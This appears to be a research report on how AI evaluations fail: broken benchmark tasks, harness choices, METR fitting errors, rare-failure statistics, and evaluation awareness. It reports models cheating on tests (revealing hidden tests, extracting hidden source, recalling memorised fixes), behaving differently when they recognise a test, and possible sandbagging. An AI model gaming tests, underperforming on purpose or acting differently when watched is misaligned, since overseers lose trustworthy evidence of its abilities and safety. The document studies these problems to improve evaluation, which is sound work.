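According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the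 138 problems (59.4%).

In just over a third of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the fix that the description didn't mention. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three faults in a mathematics library function at once, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

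The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, not much above the best score at the time.

Some models solved faulty problems because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was missing from the problem description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

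In SWE-bench Verified, overly strict tests lowered scores, while memorized answers raised them. Recalculating a score from the record of passes and failures would have revealed neither error, because it would have given exactly the same score.

OpenAI's audit could not measure every kind of fault equally well. It examined only problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. A test that accepted an incorrect fix would usually have recorded a success, so the audit would have missed it. METR had the same difficulty when it looked for faulty tasks by reading failed attempts.

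### The replacement had faults too

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also adopted it for a public dashboard, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, counting 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before looking at the filter's analysis,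 and counted 249 as broken.

The difference of 49 tasks is almost 7% of the benchmark. Two careful reviews of the same material can evidently differ on whether a vague description is unfair or merely difficult, so a regulator could not expect two graders to reach exactly the same verdicts.

This time, OpenAI also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in only 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3%, although a model that solved only the sound tasks could score no more than about 70%. They must have passed some broken tasks, either because the tests were lenient or because they guessed, remembered or copied what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped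 the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable. That is a nuisance for a company selling a coding model, but it helps a company arguing in a safety case that its model cannot do something dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Its audits show that a developer will spend a great deal of expert time on a benchmark that appears to understate its models' abilities. They are weaker evidence of how hard a developer would look for the same fault in a test of its model's ability to help build a weapon, where a low score benefits the developer.

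### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer. If the problem is badly posed or the reference answer is wrong, a model that reasons correctly can still receive no credit, and few people know enough mathematics to notice the error.

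On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores. The corrected version came out on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, Epoch corrected or deleted 19 of the 50 problems.

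The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts. Whether the errors mattered therefore depends on how the scores were used. Someone choosing the best model for mathematics would probably have picked the same one before and after the corrections. But a regulator comparing one model's score with a fixed limit could have made the wrong decision, because an error that shifts every model's score equally can still put a model on the wrong side of the limit.

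SWE-bench's problems were public, so OpenAI's engineers could inspect them, but models could also learn the answers from their training data. Epoch has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems, which gives better protection against memorised answers but leaves fewer people able to report a mistake. OpenAI funded the benchmark and is one of the organisations with wider access, including exclusive access to part of it. A regulator that wanted a secret test set checked would have to arrange for independent mathematicians to see it.

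Epoch and OpenAI both used AI to find faults in the tests, and OpenAI thinks these faults are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago. If so, this part of an independent check should take less work, although both organisations still needed experts to confirm what the AI had flagged.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests every model in the same deliberately plain harness.

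OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved an old problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff read through the model's attempts and traced much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again before the next move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages.

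OpenAI reran the public games, retaining the model's reasoning and summarising older material instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons.

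| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in the second harness with the reasoning setting at "none" than in the first at maximum effort. The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia.

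The Standard harness is a defensible choice. ARC Prize wanted a minimal interface that treats all companies' models alike, and it thinks a truly general AI should cope with one. OpenAI prefers the settings that its customers use. The two harnesses measure different things, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. But a developer arguing that its model lacks some dangerous ability should report the score from the harness on which the model performs best, because an attacker could use that harness too.

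Rebuilding the Standard harness from its specification would have produced another score of about 63%. To find the 99.9% score, a checker would have had to question the specification itself, as OpenAI's staff did when a score of 7.8% seemed too low for a model they knew well. A regulator's staff might not know a new model well enough to be suspicious of a low score.

How scores are labelled also matters. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. TNW admits that it did this in its own launch coverage, and says the comparable figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

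### Cheating and the treatment of long tasks

METR scored one set of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts under three rules and got three estimates, from 11.3 to more than 270 hours. In some of those attempts, the model inserted code into its intermediate submissions to reveal what a hidden test contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Counting these attempts as failures gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. The upper end was so high because METR had no results left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and those results had constrained the curve.

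All three rules depend on finding the cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, staff look for others by hand, and several people then decide how to score them. A cheating attempt that nobody catches stays in the data as a success. A second team could test this step by marking the same transcripts without seeing which attempts METR flagged. METR also thinks that the wording of a task's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, but re-marking old transcripts could not measure that effect.

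### The penalty in METR's fitting program

The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 amounted to an assumption that $\beta$, the slope of the success curve, was probably close to zero, and that task length therefore had little effect on success. METR now says that pulling the slope towards zero was not well motivated. Pulling each model's slope towards the average for all models would have made more sense. In METR's later tests, giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative.

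The damage depended on how capable the model was. Suppose the data tell us reliably that a model succeeds with probability $p$ on tasks of length $t$. Rearranging METR's formula gives the 50% horizon:

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a penalty lowers the slope from 1 to 0.8.

| Model | What the data establish | Horizon if $\beta = 1$ | Horizon if $\beta = 0.8$ |
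|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% success on 4-hour tasks | 9.3 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Weak | 30% success on 10-minute tasks | 4.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The flatter curve makes the strong model look stronger and the weak one weaker. METR found the same pattern in its real results. Because the weak models were mostly older, the penalty would also have made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

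METR had published its analysis code and raw data, so anyone could have refitted the curve and noticed the difference. In its explanation, METR does not name the person who did. The change log for 3 March has one line about a "regularization mistake". On 20 March, METR followed with a long technical note covering the formula, the size of the effect and a search for similar problems.

That search found several choices that matter as much as the mistake. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that the model is good at the type of task involved. Training on the public tasks could also have explained the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

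METR is least sure about the human completion times. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated them, so the longest times are probably too high on average. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to times with no error. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. METR warns against relying on the exact figure because the extrapolation goes beyond its data. But the test suggests that a reviewer who caught the coding mistake and accepted the recorded times would have fixed only the smaller of the two errors.

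### Faults around the test

From July 2026, AI developers also disclosed that they had misconfigured some of their cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. Such faults lie in the settings around the test, such as which machines the model can reach. Recalculating the score from the recorded passes and failures would not reveal them. Rebuilding the harness might not either, because it would run with the checker's own settings. The checker would have to inspect the configuration the developer used, or search the logs for connections the design did not allow.

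A regulator needs to know when a fault like this began, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told anyone else. A long delay before discovery suggests that nobody was watching the tests closely. If the developer then took a long time to tell anyone, that suggests it was reluctant to report the fault.

### How long the errors lasted

SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit, and SWE-bench Pro for at least eight. FrontierMath's errors had persisted for more than a year. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, so its penalty apparently affected about a year of results. Developers release several models in that time. Evaluators may have only a few weeks with each one, and METR says a single time horizon takes at least one to two weeks to measure.

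This is a reason to check the software before anyone needs its results. A grader or a fitting program changes little from one model to the next, so an independent team could re-derive it once and then check only the changes, instead of starting work days before a release.

We can't tell from these cases how often evaluation software is wrong. People chose which benchmarks to examine, sometimes because they already suspected a problem, and nobody publishes audits that find no errors. But these benchmarks are among the most widely used in the field, and hundreds of people had a reason to look closely at SWE-bench. A developer's private test for dangerous abilities has far fewer users who might notice a mistake, so it would be surprising if such tests were much less error-prone.

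### A worked example

The following case is invented. A developer has promised not to release a model that can complete more than 20% of 200 hacking tasks. The developer runs the evaluation, counts 36 successes and reports 18%.

An independent team writes its own grader from the published marking rules and applies it to the stored attempts. The team finds nine correct solutions that the developer's grader had rejected because they printed the answer in an unexpected format. It also finds six attempts in which the test computer crashed before the model could finish. The developer's software had recorded those as failures, although the rules require excluding them.

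| Stage | Successes | Attempts counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the developer reported it | 36 | 200 | 18.0% |
| With the nine correct solutions accepted | 45 | 200 | 22.5% |
| With the six crashed runs excluded as well | 45 | 194 | 23.2% |

The model now appears to be over the limit. Most of the change comes from the grader, as the crashes alone would have raised the score only to 18.6%.

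Each score also has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary if the developer drew a new set of similar tasks. For a score $p$ on $n$ attempts,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 2.7 percentage points for the original score and 3.0 for the corrected one. The original score of 18% was therefore less than one standard error below the 20% limit, and a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would score 18% or lower more than a quarter of the time. The corrected score is just over one standard error above the limit, and the same model would score at least that high about one time in seven.

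So neither the developer's original score nor the checkers' corrected one establishes whether the model's true success rate is below the 20% limit. If the developer promised only that the measured score would be below the limit, the correction reverses the decision. If the developer has to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 20%, the model should have failed from the start, because that standard allows at most 31 successes on 200 tasks and the original count was already higher. Re-derivation would then have corrected the number without changing the outcome, and anyone could have rejected the safety claim in a minute by calculating the standard error.

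Chance cannot explain the five-point gap between the two scores, because both come from the same attempts. More tasks would have reduced the standard error but would not have fixed a grader that rejects correct answers.

The checkers should also examine the 36 attempts that the developer counted as successes. If seven of those were cheating, and the rules counted cheating as failure, the score would drop to 38 out of 194, or 19.6%, putting the model back under the limit. Checking for only one kind of mistake will bias the score, upward if the team looks only for wrongly rejected answers and downward if it looks only for cheating.

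### Who has to hear about a correction

OpenAI, Epoch and METR all published the corrections described here, and none of them cited a legal duty to do so. In its change log, Epoch gives the number of problems it altered in each part of the benchmark and links to the old version. METR gave both the old and new formulas. A reader who had relied on an earlier score could find out what had changed.

According to TNW, the magazine Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The first copy gave Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. The figure changed to 2% later that day and afterwards back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic, though most did not.

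OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. That is true, but it leaves unclear which of those had changed. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on AI training data, saw the changes as ordinary last-minute work and suggested that companies adopt a norm of saying what changed when they revise a published figure. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical. They noted that the accompanying safety document did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate the standard error.

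No rule like the nuclear industry's 50°F threshold appears to require AI developers to report errors in published scores. A ban on misleading safety statements might cover a company that knew a score was wrong and left it in place, but would not clearly cover one that quietly fixed its grader, judged the difference unimportant and used the new version for the next model.

OpenAI's two public audits show that many coding tasks were faulty. OpenAI uses evaluations of this kind in its safety decisions, but neither audit lists the earlier decisions that relied on the faulty scores or reports whether anyone reconsidered them, which is the information a regulator most needs.

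## What re-derivation cannot show about a learned model

Framatome's engineers could check LOCTA against a heat balance, but nobody wrote equations for how a large AI model should answer a question. Training adjusted billions of numerical weights until its outputs scored well, and those weights are the only complete description of the model. An independent team can therefore re-derive the software around the model but not the model itself.

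To show that conventional software meets its specification, engineers rely largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They also report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. AI developers therefore usually cannot carry out the verification step that aviation does best.

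### Why not train the model again?

Unlike the Duke predictors, a frontier model takes months to train in a large data centre. The checker would also need the developer's training data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets.

A second model trained the same way would still differ from the first. Training starts from random weights, shuffles the examples, and splits its calculations across thousands of chips, which introduces small rounding differences. Later stages train the model on its own attempts at tasks, so an early difference changes the data it is later trained on.

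McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured the effect on a small scale. They trained 100 copies of one language model for the same task, changing only the random choices. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On harder questions about whether a sentence still follows when its subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A retrained frontier model could likewise match the original's benchmark scores but differ in the rare behaviour that worries a regulator. If the two models disagreed, nobody could tell whether the developer had made a mistake.

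### Zero failures in n attempts

The checker therefore has to test the developer's own model, which gives different answers on different runs. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It calculates a score $z_i$ for each possible token, and the software then draws one at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours the token with the highest score. One different token near the start of a long task can lead to a different plan and a different result. Always choosing the top token removes most of this variation, but not all. The order in which chips add numbers can depend on what else they are processing, and the resulting rounding differences may change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores comes out on top.

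This matters most for rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts on average. A developer who runs 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and a checker who does the same has an 18% chance of seeing two. Their results could therefore differ even if both have working software and honest records.

Seeing no failures still puts a limit on the failure rate $p$. The chance of $n$ independent attempts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, the expression behind the British nuclear regulator's 46,000 tests. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that reduces this chance to 5%:

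$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, the tester needs about three million. If one of $n$ attempts fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so the first claim would require about 4,700 attempts.

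The bound is very loose when the sample is small. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten AI alignment papers for any independent verification of their central claims and found none. The 95% interval for the share of such papers with independent verification still extended to 27.8%.

Three million attempts are possible for short questions but slow for long tasks. At ten minutes each, they would take 57 years in sequence, or three weeks with 1,000 copies of the model running at once. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a popular model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times daily.

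The attempts also have to be independent, and running the same task repeatedly does not supply that. If a tester runs $k$ tasks $m$ times each, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a task (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the attempts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 tasks, 30 runs of each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 3,000 attempts count as about 194. The bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. A checker who repeats the developer's 100 tasks another 30 times barely improves it, because the shortage is of tasks.

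### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers met this problem long before AI models became capable. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems that must almost never fail. Civil aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating this rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the test would still take 34 years.

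Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program, and multiplying the versions' failure rates, does not avoid this problem. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail together far less often if their failures are independent, but they objected that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the original claim.

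Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a record without failures should lead a reasonable person to expect. Their argument has a simple form for separate attempts. Someone who begins by regarding every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then sees $n$ successes, should give the next $m$ attempts this chance of all succeeding:

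$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m$ equals $n$, the chance is just over one half, so a model that has passed 3,000 attempts has only about an even chance of passing the next 3,000. After those 3,000 passes, we can have 95% confidence of no failure for about the next 158 attempts.

An assessor with good prior reasons for confidence can claim more. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including experience with similar systems, sound development methods and mathematical proof, and found that they fell well short of supporting the most extreme claims. For a learned model, proof is mostly unavailable, and experience with earlier models is a doubtful guide to a model with new abilities.

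All these calculations, like ONR's, assume that the tests resemble actual use. Attackers make that less likely by searching for inputs that the tests missed. Navaie argues that a capable general-purpose system has an effectively unlimited range of inputs and outputs, so no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance. Navaie adds that clinical trials cannot cover every patient either, but they still make claims about medicines more reliable.

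### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail to resemble use because the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The most direct evidence of this comes from models' chains of thought.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during an experimental part of its training. They tested each snapshot's honesty and obedience. In one test, the model answered a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board that could deny it upgrades. Across the snapshots, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned being in this kind of test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such exercises and had not yet reached any safety stage.

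Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave further details on OpenAI's alignment research blog in March 2026. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill, so the model was not simply calling everything an alignment test. Longer reasoning did not explain the rise either. In another exercise, they told the model that a score above some threshold would block its release. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training, but not in a version where a score below the threshold would block release. The model had apparently learned to consider the consequences of its score.

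Another way to measure a model's ability to tell evaluations from ordinary use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. They showed these to 12 models and asked each up to five questions about where a record came from. They then calculated the chance that a model would rate a random evaluation as more likely to be an evaluation than a random piece of ordinary use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

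This measures what a model can do when prompted, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted, and it assumes that the model answers honestly. The materials also affect the scores. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in scores for ordinary-use records depended on which model had written them.

A model may write that it is being tested, or recognize the test without saying so, and the rates of the two can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an AISI comparison of two Claude models in which written recognition fell while silent recognition rose. Apollo's results for two OpenAI models, reported by the trade publication Forkast, show a similar fall in written recognition but include no measure of silent recognition. Anthropic has tried examining its models' internal signals,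 and the figures in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) are the share of transcripts in which those signals linked test recognition to a concrete choice.

| Source of the figures | What counted as recognition | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cited by Donnelly and colleagues | Model mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% (Opus 4.5) | 2.3% (Opus 4.6) |
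| AISI, cited by Donnelly and colleagues | Model identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% (Opus 4.5) | 45.5% (Opus 4.6) |
| Apollo, cited by Forkast | Model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 43% (GPT-5.5 checkpoint) | 16% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Anthropic, cited by cheema | Internal signals linked to a choice | 32% (Opus 5) | 43% (Mythos 5.2) |

The rows come from different tests, so percentages cannot be compared across rows. But a regulator who saw only the first row would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised fewer tests than Opus 4.5.

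Rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few cases in its exercises of models mentioning that they were being tested, but acknowledged that some probably noticed without writing it down. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months.

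### Does recognition change what the model does?

Models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested, and the direction of the change varies. In November 2026, the LessWrong writer peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a public programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

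OpenAI found the opposite effect. In Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), all six models did worse in a safety test than in similar situations in actual use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test checked whether a model working on a long task obeyed warnings. The cases from actual use came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from actual use.

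The model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to explain much of the gap. It succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly guessed that it should obey the warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the task. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched actual use only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

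Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which whether a model mentioned a test had little effect on its behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Declining seems right when an evaluator cannot estimate how much that recognition affects the model's behaviour.

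### Why an exact replication inherits the bias

Let $a$ be the share of attempts in which the model recognises a test, $r_1$ its rate of bad behaviour when it does and $r_0$ the rate when it does not. The test measures

$$m = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

In actual use, the model suspects a test in a smaller share of cases, $a'$. The test result then differs from the rate in use by

$$(a-a')(r_1-r_0)$$

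If $r_1$ and $r_0$ are peralice's 7% and 34%, and the model suspects a test in 70% of test attempts and 10% of attempts in use, the measured rate is 15%, while the rate in use is 31%.

A checker who rebuilds the harness from its specification gives the model the same clues, so $a$, $r_1$ and $r_0$ stay the same and the checker also gets 15%. Running more attempts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. A regulator cannot correct for this by adding a fixed safety margin, because $r_1 - r_0$ was negative for Fable 5.2 but would have been positive for OpenAI's six models.

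The checker has to keep changing the clues, for example by using new tasks modelled on actual requests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that newer models notice inconsistencies in simulated tools and invented data that earlier models missed. A harness that an independent team has verified line by line can therefore become misleading when a new model arrives, even if the code hasn't changed. OpenAI did find that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in actual use, so a biased test may still rank models usefully.

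Sandbagging causes a related problem for tests of dangerous abilities, since a low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that it deliberately underperformed. Regrading the same attempts with a second grader will reproduce the low score either way, and so will rerunning the test on a rebuilt harness that gives the model the same reason to underperform. Outside reviewers raised this problem with Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To tell the two explanations apart, a checker needs evidence from outside the original test, such as the model's performance on related tasks or after further training.

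### Graders that make the same mistakes

Re-derivation relies on the assumption that two teams will rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

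Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. A later analysis found that some students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that affected the same difficult inputs.

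A second program is still useful, since most failures in one version did not occur in most of the others. But a regulator should not multiply two error rates to estimate the chance that both teams are wrong. The students wrote a small program in a university course, so the factor of ten may not apply to professional evaluation software.

AI graders give a stronger reason for caution, because companies train language models on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. In *Great Models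 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Suppose that two AI graders each misjudge 5% of 1,000 attempts, deciding only whether the attempt passed or failed. The figures below are invented.

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| First grader's errors | 50 | 50 |
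| Errors that the second grader exposes | 47 or 48 | 25 |
| Attempts on which the graders disagree | 95 | 50 |
| Agreement between the graders | 90.5% | 95% |

The graders that share errors agree more often, so a developer could present the less useful check as the more reassuring one. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss half of the first grader's mistakes. Experts should also mark a random sample of the attempts on which the graders agree. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate across all such attempts.

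### What transcripts and internal access add

With black-box access, a checker can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it calculates while processing an input). Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception need white-box access because models can distinguish tests from actual use.

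Full transcripts fall between the two if they include the model's reasoning. A checker can use them to regrade attempts, look for cheating and see when a model mentions a test, but reading them takes skill. During o3's training, the model began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it, and OpenAI's staff needed extensive manual review to notice.

Transcripts also cannot show what a model has left out. In one test of whether o3 would falsify a log, reasoning about oversight or grading dropped from 54.9% of attempts late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

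With access to the weights, a checker can run more direct experiments. The checker can train a copy of the model further on correct answers. If its score on a dangerous task jumps after very little training, the original low score probably understated what the model could do. The checker can also suppress the internal signal associated with being tested and run the test again. Anthropic did this with one of its models, apparently Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage reporting that suppressing one such signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing others had much smaller effects. This second experiment at least gives an estimate of $r_1 - r_0$, which recalculating the original score could not provide.

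But the checker has to find the right signal. Donnelly and colleagues tested existing tools on a model they had trained for the purpose. The model marked prompts it treated as tests by writing a section sign (§) in its answer, but its reasoning mostly didn't mention tests. When they added a statement that the prompt was not an evaluation, the sign appeared less than 1% of the time.

They then tried to use the model's activations to predict the sign before it appeared. Linear probes look for a direction in the activations that separates tests from ordinary use. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into the words they make more likely. An Activation Oracle is a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations. For the version of each tool with the best median score, the table gives the chance that it ranked a prompt that produced the sign above one that did not.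 As before, guessing would score 0.5.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with actual users | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH reasoning problems | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

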